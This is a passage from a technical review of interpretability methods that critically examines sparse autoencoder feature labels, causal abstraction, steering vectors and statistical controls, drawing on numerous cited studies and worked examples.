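The researchers measure how consistent a feature's effect is by the average cosine similarity between its Δ lists in pairs of contexts, which compares the lists' directions and ignores their sizes. This similarity can be low even when the feature does the same job in each context. Suppose a feature helps a model to copy a word. Removing it lowers the logit for "apple" where the word is "apple", and the logit for "car" where the word is "car". If nothing else changes, the similarity between the two lists is 0.

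Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like because they support an operation on whatever the context supplies. They found candidates by looking for features active on nearly all examples of a task, such as copying a word that followed an earlier pattern or applying a made-up rule. Value-like features carry stable information, such as which country a city is in. They chose these by training a mask to find features that could change the country the model gives for a city.

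The table shows the results for three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B. It leaves out value-like features that were active in fewer than eight usable contexts.

| Features | Number | One stable direction | Some other simple pattern | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,090 | 6,620 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 435 | 718 |
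| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 533 | 1,211 |

At most about 1 per cent of the features in any row had one stable direction. This was not because the features were unimportant. In one SAE, removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine randomly chosen comparable features left it at 94 per cent on average.

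The table overstates the disorder in two respects. First, the last column combines features whose effects were spread over many directions with features that fitted none of the categories. The second group is larger in every row, and failing to fit a category is more a missing result than evidence of disorder. Second, the mask selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, as relevant to the country of a city, and many of those probably had little to do with countries. The study also covers only one layer of one small model, with at most 64 contexts for each feature.

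A feature's effect can be predictable even when it falls on different logits in different contexts. From the label "copies the word that followed this pattern last time", a reader can predict exactly which logit will fall in each context. The results count against labelling a feature with a topic and expecting it to promote that topic through the same fixed change to the logits every time.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a different kind of instability, in which a feature's activity stays the same but its effect shrinks. Using GPT-2 small, Munigety trained a small SAE on 2,000 sentences from the indirect object task described earlier and found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer and barely active when it was the wrong one.

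Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference on sentences containing its name by about 0.7, out of 3.8, and hardly affected other sentences. Removing the fifteen most selective features together still left the model right 98 per cent of the time. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer without being necessary for it. The conclusion is fair, but the 98 per cent is less striking than it seems, because each feature is mostly specific to one name, so removing fifteen of them removes roughly one relevant feature from any given sentence.

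Selectivity was a poor predictor of a feature's effect. Among the ten features tested, the correlation between selectivity and the effect of removal was −0.56. With ten features, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9 per cent of the time. The measurements also varied between tests. Removing the "Sid" feature, the most selective, had an effect of 0.34 in this test and 0.85 in a later one with the same kind of sentence. This evidence is too weak to conclude that selective features matter less, but there is no sign here that they matter more.

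When Munigety changed the sentence frame to "it was John who handed a drink to", the average effect of removing a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42, even though the features remained strongly active on their names. The effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08 for "Sid", but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for "Mary". The model still solved the task, and the attention heads known from earlier work contributed as before.

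The features still perfectly separated sentences with their name from sentences without it, so checking a label only by whether the feature was active would not have revealed a problem. Changing the places and objects in the original frame had much less effect, lowering the average to 0.79. These results come from ten features in a very small model, with an SAE of 1,024 features trained on one template. They show that rewording can change a feature's effect even when the feature still detects its name, but they don't establish that this usually happens.

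### Are the features at fault, or the labels?

Defenders of SAEs can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the features are sound, but that researchers have chosen the wrong ones for steering and described them badly. Several of the cases fit this account. The "coff" feature's behaviour is consistent with a correct label. So is the "primary" feature's, if the label is "the previous word is *primary*", because "school" is then the obvious next word. Filtering features by output score improved steering without changing the SAE, as did using Stack Exchange tags as labels in Jørgensen and Hansen's reply to AxBench.

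The reply is a good defence of SAEs as a steering tool, but a much weaker defence of labels taken from activating text. Both the output score and OpenAI's attribution find useful features by measuring or estimating the effect directly. If researchers have to do that first, they aren't learning which features are useful from the activating text. Arad and colleagues also conclude that input activations have little power to predict which features will steer well. The best evidence on the other side is the Stack Exchange result, where labels based on activity alone often worked. However, that result covered only the 50 best-matched features on each forum.

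A better label also can't explain why the feature's effect halved in the reworded sentences when its activity hardly changed. The name was the same, and the label was as accurate as before. Other parts of the network may have contributed more to the output after the rewording. If so, the effect of removing a feature depends on what else the network is doing at the time, which a description of the feature alone can't include.

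A fairly direct experiment could measure how much of the failure is due to labels. Researchers would pick features at random from several SAEs and models before looking at their effects. They would write three labels for each feature, one from the texts that activate it, one from the tokens it promotes, and one from both. Labels could describe operations as well as topics. Someone who had seen only one label would then predict which outputs would change, and in which direction, on new passages, some of them reworded. After these predictions, the researchers would remove the feature where it is naturally active and, in a separate test, amplify it.

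Two comparisons would help interpret the scores. Shuffling the labels among the features shows how well a predictor can do by guessing. Using a feature's measured effect on half of the passages to predict its effect on the other half shows the best a fixed description could do. Labels that describe an operation might do better. If carefully written labels from activating text come close to that second score, poor labelling was the problem. If only labels based on output come close, activating text is the wrong source for labels meant to predict effects. If the second score is low and no description of an operation improves on it, the features don't have a stable effect to describe, and rewriting their labels won't help.

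## How broad a label does the evidence support?

A label such as "deception" covers lies in any language, genre or wording. The evidence for it is usually a few dozen passages, mostly in English and often those where the feature is most active. The label can fit those passages but be wrong about most of the others it seems to cover, even if nobody uses it to predict the feature's effect.

### Precision and recall

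Two fractions measure how well a label fits a feature's activity:

precision = (passages where the feature is active and the concept is present) / (passages where the feature is active)

recall = (passages where the feature is active and the concept is present) / (passages where the concept is present)

The Arabic feature described earlier had fairly high precision but missed some Arabic text, which lowered its recall. (Some papers treat the label as the predictor and the feature's activity as the truth, which swaps the two terms.)

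Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 passages through a model and a feature is active in 1,000 of them. The 20 passages with the strongest activity all contain a lie, so the researcher labels the feature "deception". Someone then reads the other 980 passages in which the feature is active.

| Strength of activity | Active passages | Passages with deception | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
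| Next 180 | 180 | 120 | 67% |
| Remaining 800 | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |

If 600 of the 100,000 passages contain deception and the feature is active on 240 of them, recall is 40 per cent. Perhaps the feature responds not to deception itself but to accusations and denials, which often accompany lies. It would then be active when a politician truthfully denies a rumour, and inactive on a forged invoice that nobody has questioned.

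An easy test would not reveal the problem. Suppose a judge uses only the label to separate the top 20 passages from 20 random inactive ones. Only 360 of the 99,000 inactive passages contain deception, so there is a 93 per cent chance that none of the 20 inactive passages does, and the judge sorts every passage correctly.

Making a label broader tends to raise precision and lower recall. "Text about people" might fit all 1,000 active passages, giving 100 per cent precision, but if it fits 50,000 passages in total, recall is 2 per cent. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active on cats and dogs. "Animal" has perfect precision and "dog" has perfect recall, but "pet" has both. A researcher who checks only active passages therefore has little reason to reject a label for being too broad.

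Even high precision and recall don't prove that the labelled concept triggers the feature, because the concept may just accompany the real trigger. To find out, the researcher has to edit the text so that one changes without the other.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the model's final activation for a sentence. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to be about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it seemed to be about historical events, or sentences that open with a date. On novels, the top sentences described characters taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Any one dataset would have supported a confident label, but that label would not have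 predicted the top sentences in the other two datasets.

The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also tested random directions, which there was no reason to think were meaningful. Two annotators agreed that the top sentences shared a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons and 82 per cent of the random directions, compared with 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets of sentences.

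Part of their explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so a different group of sentences ranks highest in each.

The sample was small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and included no sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. But the results show that a clear theme among the top examples from one dataset is weak evidence that a label applies generally, or even that the unit means anything.

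### GPT-4's labels on new sentences

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, tested 300 of the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All had simulation scores of at least 0.8, so they were among the best available.

To measure recall, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated. Average recall was 0.64. A neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday, and one labelled "color-related words" did not activate on magenta. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the label. Average precision was 0.50, so about half of the activating text fell outside the label. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56.

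Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This is partly expected, because the simulation scores were all between 0.8 and 1. But Huang and colleagues show how a poor label can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses five passages where the neuron is most active and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one.

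They also tested the labels with interchange interventions, on prompts such as "The capital of Canada is". Except on tasks involving numbers, swapping the neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept worked no better than swapping randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons whose activity closely tracked the concept on the test inputs worked much better. So the model had neurons that carried these concepts, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

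### When a narrower feature takes over

SAE features have their own recall problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguish this problem from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. For example, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Splitting does little harm if researchers find both features and label them accordingly.

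In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive in particular cases because a more specific feature has taken over its role. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its component along the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

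The sparsity penalty in SAE training encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the word. In the training formula given earlier, the penalty is 2λ if each direction has its own feature. A single feature for the sum, which has length √2, reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the single feature. In a toy experiment with four known properties, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the more general feature stopped responding when both properties were present.

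Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others, and found more in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem because it counts only cases where a single other feature clearly dominates. But they tested only spelling, where every example of the general property is also a specific word, and other concepts may be less affected.

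No ordinary label fits an absorbed feature well. An accurate label would have to list every exception, as in "starts with S, except *short*", and the exceptions are hard to guess from the examples that activate the feature.

### Recall without a label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on text that closely resembles passages that do activate them. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. The test used no labels, so a bad label could not have caused a low score.

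In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had label scores of 0.9 or more. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Annotators compared 62 of the new passages that had failed to activate their feature with the original examples, and rated 79 per cent indistinguishable from them, against 83 per cent for passages that did activate the feature. Bad writing alone therefore does not explain the failures.

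By this measure, only 6 per cent of the highly scored features had poor recall. But the researchers had to exclude 79 per cent of the features they sampled, because these were too rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. They also deliberately kept the new passages close to the old ones, so the test doesn't show whether a feature responds to the concept in an unfamiliar form. As with absorption, wider SAEs did worse on average.

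### The same sentence in Serbian

People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple program can convert one into the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change a sentence's script while keeping its language, wording and meaning the same.

The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases checked by native speakers. It selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content rather than form. The table shows the percentage of cases in which these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

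| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In the later layers, paraphrasing an English sentence did much less harm than translating it into Serbian. Paraphrasing the Serbian text changed its miss rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

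Calling these English features would be just as wrong. Karne also compared all the features active on an English sentence with those active on its Russian paraphrase. On average, 39 per cent of the features active on either sentence were active on both, compared with 13 per cent for unrelated sentences. The misses increase as a form becomes rarer on the web, so a lack of training text may explain them, but the study did not test this directly.

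The selected features had to be active in English and Russian, which gave those two languages an advantage, so Karne treats the gap between them and Serbian as an upper limit. The gap between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The study also recorded activity only on the last token, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. Labels from a second language model gave almost the same ratio between the scripts, which suggests that the ratio comes from the features rather than the labeller.

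### Features for reasoning

Broad labels are especially risky for abstract concepts, because text about them often has a recognisable style. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing activity on worked solutions with activity on ordinary text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features whose activity differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text that contained no reasoning. This markedly raised activity in 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination.

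A language model wrote counterexamples for the remaining features the researchers analysed. A chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine activated one of the supposed reasoning features, but a reworded argument about a rational number did not. None of the features met all three of the researchers' criteria: activate on reasoning, stay inactive on text that merely sounds like reasoning, and remain stable when the same reasoning is reworded.

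Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, a word like "wait" has one fixed direction, while the rest of a reasoning passage varies across many directions. The sparsity penalty reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. Suppose λ is 0.3, the word contributes 1 along its own direction, and the rest contributes 0.1 along each of 100 directions. Both parts have length 1, but the penalty leaves the word with a coefficient of 0.85 and removes the rest.

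A feature that fails these strict criteria might still detect reasoning quite well in ordinary text, but "phrases common in worked solutions" would describe it better than "reasoning".

### Can better labelling solve the problem?

Defenders of broad labels can reply that the labels are summaries that help researchers decide where to look. Nobody can read a detailed description of every feature in a dictionary of millions, and a researcher who finds a feature labelled "deception" can test it before relying on the label.

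Wider sampling also helps, since labels based only on the strongest examples tend to miss the weaker ones. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow for this feature, and "the word *stop*" is too broad. Top examples can lead to either mistake because they may omit some triggers, and they don't include inactive passages, which would show where the concept ends.

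Well-chosen counterexamples can supply that limit. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on inactive sentences that closely resemble active ones. They also divide each label into structured components and revise it repeatedly, and report that both changes improve the labels. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a public label described one feature as web development instructions, but new text written from that label did not activate the feature at all. The revised label named the programming language Dart and some of its components, and text written from it activated the feature strongly.

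Such checks are practical at a fairly large scale. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model writes each label from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activity range, and another tests it on separate articles. The test passages that don't activate the feature include some that activate another feature with a similar direction.

Rewriting a label can't make a feature respond to cases it misses. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes an agent that proposed labels, ran experiments and revised its ideas. Its labels scored 82 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the standard pipeline by Paulo and colleagues and 58 per cent for labels from human experts. The post takes this as weak evidence that the features are now the limiting factor. The result could equally mean that the score doesn't rise when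 a label improves.

Using a Matryoshka SAE may help more. It trains several nested dictionaries at once, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages it to keep general features intact. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this substantially reduces absorption and splitting, although some features remain redundant or hard to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, except in Matryoshka SAEs.

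### Wording a label

A sensible rule is that a label should cover only the range of inputs on which someone has measured both precision and recall. If the tests used only English news, the label should be "accusations and denials in English news". Researchers can remove each restriction once a test shows it isn't needed.

| Broader claim | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A concept, not just a word | Text that expresses the concept without the word, and text that uses the word in another sense | Active on the former, inactive on the latter |
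| Text in general, not one dataset | Random samples from several very different datasets | Similar precision and recall in each |
| Any language, not just English | Translations into several languages and scripts, with English paraphrases for comparison | About as many misses as on the paraphrases |
| A whole category, not some members | Members from an independent list, including any that have their own feature | Few gaps, or gaps that the label mentions |
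| Only this concept | Similar passages without the concept, and active passages of every strength | High precision throughout |

To call a feature "deception" under this rule, a researcher would need to show that it activates on lies from several genres and languages, including misleading statements that are literally true. The feature would also have to stay inactive on honest mistakes and truthful denials.

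A label has to be worded clearly enough to test. Huang and colleagues point out that more than 30 per cent of GPT-4's neuron labels contain the phrase "related to", which makes it unclear what the label covers. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", is ambiguous about whether question marks count. *Semantic Regexes* (2026) replaces such phrases with a small formal language for describing patterns, and its labels are as accurate as ordinary ones.

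The precision and recall required depend on how the feature will be used. Low recall is acceptable for finding a few examples of deception, but not for an alarm, since the invented feature above would miss 360 of the 600 deceptive passages. Publishing both figures with the label would let readers judge whether the feature suits their purpose.

Sometimes a broad label fits a group of features better than it fits any one of them. "Starts with S" may be accurate for the main feature together with those that have absorbed some of its cases. But a group also needs a control. When Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on 16 neurons with similar labels, F1 rose to 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69.

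## Can different explanations fit the same evidence?

A label and a location can pass every test described so far even if other pairs would pass too. An explanation is identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Sceptics argue that most explanations of neural networks are not identifiable, so the one a researcher publishes may depend as much on the method as on the network.

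### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this by training networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations and check each one. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

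In one study, researchers first ran every circuit connecting a network's inputs to its output as a standalone network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept the interpretations in which each gate's value follows from the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

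Next, they took two programs for XOR and looked for sets of neurons that perfectly matched a program's variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches, with some for each program.

A simpler invented network shows how two interpretations can fit the same evidence. Its first layer computes h₁ = x + y and h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1). Its second layer computes a = 2h₁ − 3h₂ and b = h₂. The network outputs "true" if a − b is above 1.5.

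| Inputs | a | b | a − b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | true |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |

Neuron b computes AND. If any value of a above 0 counts as true, a computes OR, and the last step computes "OR but not AND". If only values above 1.5 count as true, a already computes XOR before the last step. Both interpretations give the right answer for every input, but they place the XOR computation at different steps.

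In this case, an interchange intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. Copying a from the inputs (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives a = 1 and b = 0, and the answer changes to "false", as the second interpretation predicts. The first wrongly predicts no change, because OR is true for both pairs of inputs. Such interventions could not distinguish the 159 matches, because all had perfect scores.

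When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

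These counts overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one redundant connection count as different explanations. The networks were also trained on very simple tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model performs far more tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but it is also far larger, which may increase it, and nobody knows which effect dominates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, because no single explanation stood out as the simplest.

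### Why a flexible enough map always fits

The other main sceptical argument applies to networks of any size. Causal abstraction needs a map between the network's activations and the variables of the proposed program. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation as this map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any program that solves a task matches any network that solves it.

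Suppose the map φ splits an activation into the proposed variable, v, and everything else, r. For a base activation b and a source activation s, the swap is

b* = φ⁻¹(v_s, r_b)

The map takes the variable from the source and the rest from the base, then converts the combination back into an activation.

The proof relies on two main assumptions. One is that different inputs never produce the same activation, so φ can recover the input from the activation and calculate any variable from it. The other is that each possible output has an activation at that layer that produces it, so φ⁻¹ can map the swapped combination to an activation.

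The earlier addition example shows why this makes the test too easy. After the swap, the map has to convert "17 + 25, with a carry of 0" into an activation. No real input produces this combination, so the map can send it to any activation, including one very close to the activation for 30 + 2. In that case, the network outputs 32, as the program predicts, even if it never uses a carry, and the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

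The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, and it shows only that a suitable map exists. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues showed that a computer can often find one, even for a network that has learned nothing. They used the indirect object task and a program with one variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. With flexible maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched the program to two small trained models that can't do the task, though less accurately by the end of those models' training.

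Flexible maps can also erase evidence about where a network holds its variables. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the network holds the variables early on. With flexible maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. For one program, however, even flexible maps reached a match of only around 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, but it does show that proving any program can fit is easier than finding the fit in practice.

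### What restricting the map restores

A rotation has much less freedom. Once a researcher fixes its directions, the formula determines where every swapped combination goes, including those that no real input produces. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance on the task. Restricting the test to linear maps therefore lets it again distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. But linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so they may have learned some of the task too.

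Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, but some recurrent networks store sequences in other ways. If a linear search fails, the variable may be absent or stored non-linearly. If non-linear maps are allowed, a successful search may not be evidence that the network stores the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

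Another restriction is to test on new cases, which Potts recommends for the same reason. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map with one set of names and tested it with another, accuracy was low. This somewhat weakens the 100 per cent result, since a researcher who had tested on new names would not have been misled. Defenders of causal abstraction can fairly reply that passing a test on unseen inputs is much harder than fitting the training examples.

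Some evidence suggests that simple maps work because the networks themselves have simple structure. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) transferred activations between 12 language models from eight families. In one example, they gave a model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation for "Germany" with another model's activation for "France", which they had rotated and rescaled. The answer changed from "Berlin" to "Paris". Across the models, the median accuracy of such transfers was 41 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when they used the model's own activation for "France".

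More flexible maps rarely did better than rotations. Cheng and colleagues also calculated the rotation from a formula instead of using gradient descent, which leaves less room for the map to learn the answers itself. The result supports using rotations for simple facts. But each transfer replaced a whole activation, so the result doesn't show which part of the activation encodes the country or how the model uses that information.

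### Random networks and random dictionaries

Feature labels for a random network can also look better than they should. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Thomas Heap and colleagues, reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often did about as well on the usual automated scores as SAEs trained on real language models.

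The labels may still be accurate, because a random network passes on information about the words in its input. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "coffee", and "the word *coffee*" may be an accurate label for it. The score shows that the feature's activity follows a pattern in the text, but not that the network learned the pattern or uses it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* puts the randomness in the SAE instead. The researchers set either the feature directions or the part that controls when features are active to random values, froze it, and trained the rest as usual. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

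Even if the directions are random, an encoder that is free to learn can still learn to switch each feature on for a recognisable kind of text. This makes the interpretability result less surprising, because a label based on activity describes only what the encoder does. The editing result is more damaging, because editing depends on the directions, and ordinary training gave no advantage over random directions.

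### Different seeds, different features

Training normally starts from random values, set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose changed only the seed between training runs. In one case, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

How closely two dictionaries agree depends on the design of the SAE. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares five designs on GPT-2 small, each with about 32 features active at a time. It measures agreement by pairing up the features of two dictionaries and averaging their similarity, so identical dictionaries would score 1.

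| Design | Share of variance reconstructed | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| TopK | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| MP-SAE | 0.98 | 0.64 |

The design with the best reconstruction had the lowest agreement. Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce feature absorption, also had low agreement, so fixing one fault may make another worse. The ranking depends partly on how agreement is measured, since MP-SAE ranked second on another measure.

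Dictionaries trained with different seeds can disagree even if their features are real. Each may contain a different sample of a larger set of real features, or they may divide the same concepts differently, with "dogs" and "cats" in one and "pets" in another. But a statement like "the model has no feature for deception" has little value if a dictionary trained with another seed might have contained one.

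A defender of SAEs can reply that some features are stable and that we can predict which ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), by Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, offers a theory that predicts which features recur across dictionary sizes and datasets. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links a feature's stability to how closely similar features crowd around it.

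This is the right kind of answer because anyone can check such a prediction by training more dictionaries. If a theory correctly predicts which features will recur, those features can't just be accidents of one training run. But recurrence doesn't establish what the features do. An SAE trained on a random network might also find the same word features every time, so the comparison with random weights is still necessary.

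### One vector, four behaviours

Steering a model along a direction changes its behaviour, but that change may not establish what the direction means. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to train a single steering vector that produces four behaviours, one of which is writing with a negative sentiment. Each behaviour occurs at a different steering strength, without the other three.

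In a second experiment, Hewitt trained one vector for each of two tasks. Each vector worked on its own, but their sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. The experiments contradict the common assumptions that scaling up a direction strengthens the same concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

One direction can act as several switches because later layers are not linear. Let s be the steering strength, and suppose three neurons in a later layer together contribute

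max(0, s − 1) − 2·max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

This is zero up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is zero again from 3 onwards. Another three neurons could respond only to strengths between 4 and 6 and trigger something else. (This is an illustration of how it could happen, not a mechanism that Hewitt identified.)

Two researchers who tested Hewitt's vector at different strengths could give it different labels, each with good evidence. A steering result therefore supports a claim about a direction at the strength tested. The tennis feature mentioned earlier, whose effect also changed with strength, is a milder example that nobody designed.

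One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because he trained them to behave this way. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural, and that trained vectors steer better than those from SAEs or differences in means. The objection still has some force, because a counterexample built on purpose shows that steering doesn't guarantee meaning, but doesn't show how often the inference from steering to meaning fails for directions found in other ways. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. Researchers could at least steer at a range of strengths and report where the label holds.

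Another test is whether a vector that produces a concept contains the SAE feature labelled with that concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into SAE features, using four steering methods and five layers. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Perhaps very different directions can produce the same behaviour. But many of the concepts came from AxBench, which had some poor labels, so the matching feature may often have been mislabelled.

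### Statistical remedies

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result in a version of the language model BERT with random weights, where some patterns of activity were "significantly" correlated with whether a film review was positive.

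Correcting for the number of tests removes that kind of error, but it doesn't help when several explanations fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this problem to two causes that need different remedies. Methods that only observe a network, such as probes and SAEs, often allow too many possible explanations, so researchers should restrict which ones they consider. With methods that intervene, the problem is often that the network has several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself. Restricting the explanations doesn't help much there, and researchers need more varied interventions, like the swap that distinguished OR from XOR in the invented network.

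The paper also recommends null models, which are versions of the network that lack the mechanism in question. Researchers run the whole analysis on B of these and calculate

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models matches the real network's score, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The size of the gap between the real network and the null models also matters. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the results of 90 per cent of interventions, where guessing would give 50. If the same method reaches 82 per cent on random networks, training accounts for only 8 of the 40 points above guessing.

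Random weights are only one possible null model. Researchers can also randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the network, and each rules out a different alternative. None of these controls rules out a rival explanation of the trained network, so researchers should test rival explanations directly. If several still fit the evidence, researchers should report all of them, along with how much the results change with the seed, the dataset and the prompts.

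Enkhbayar (2025) applies such a method in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, testing which of the 512 most active features in one SAE for a small language model help to predict the sentiment of film reviews. For each feature, he made a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other features but no connection of its own to the sentiment. The method selects a feature only if it is clearly more useful for the prediction than its knockoff. It selected 129 features and is designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries among them below 10 per cent.

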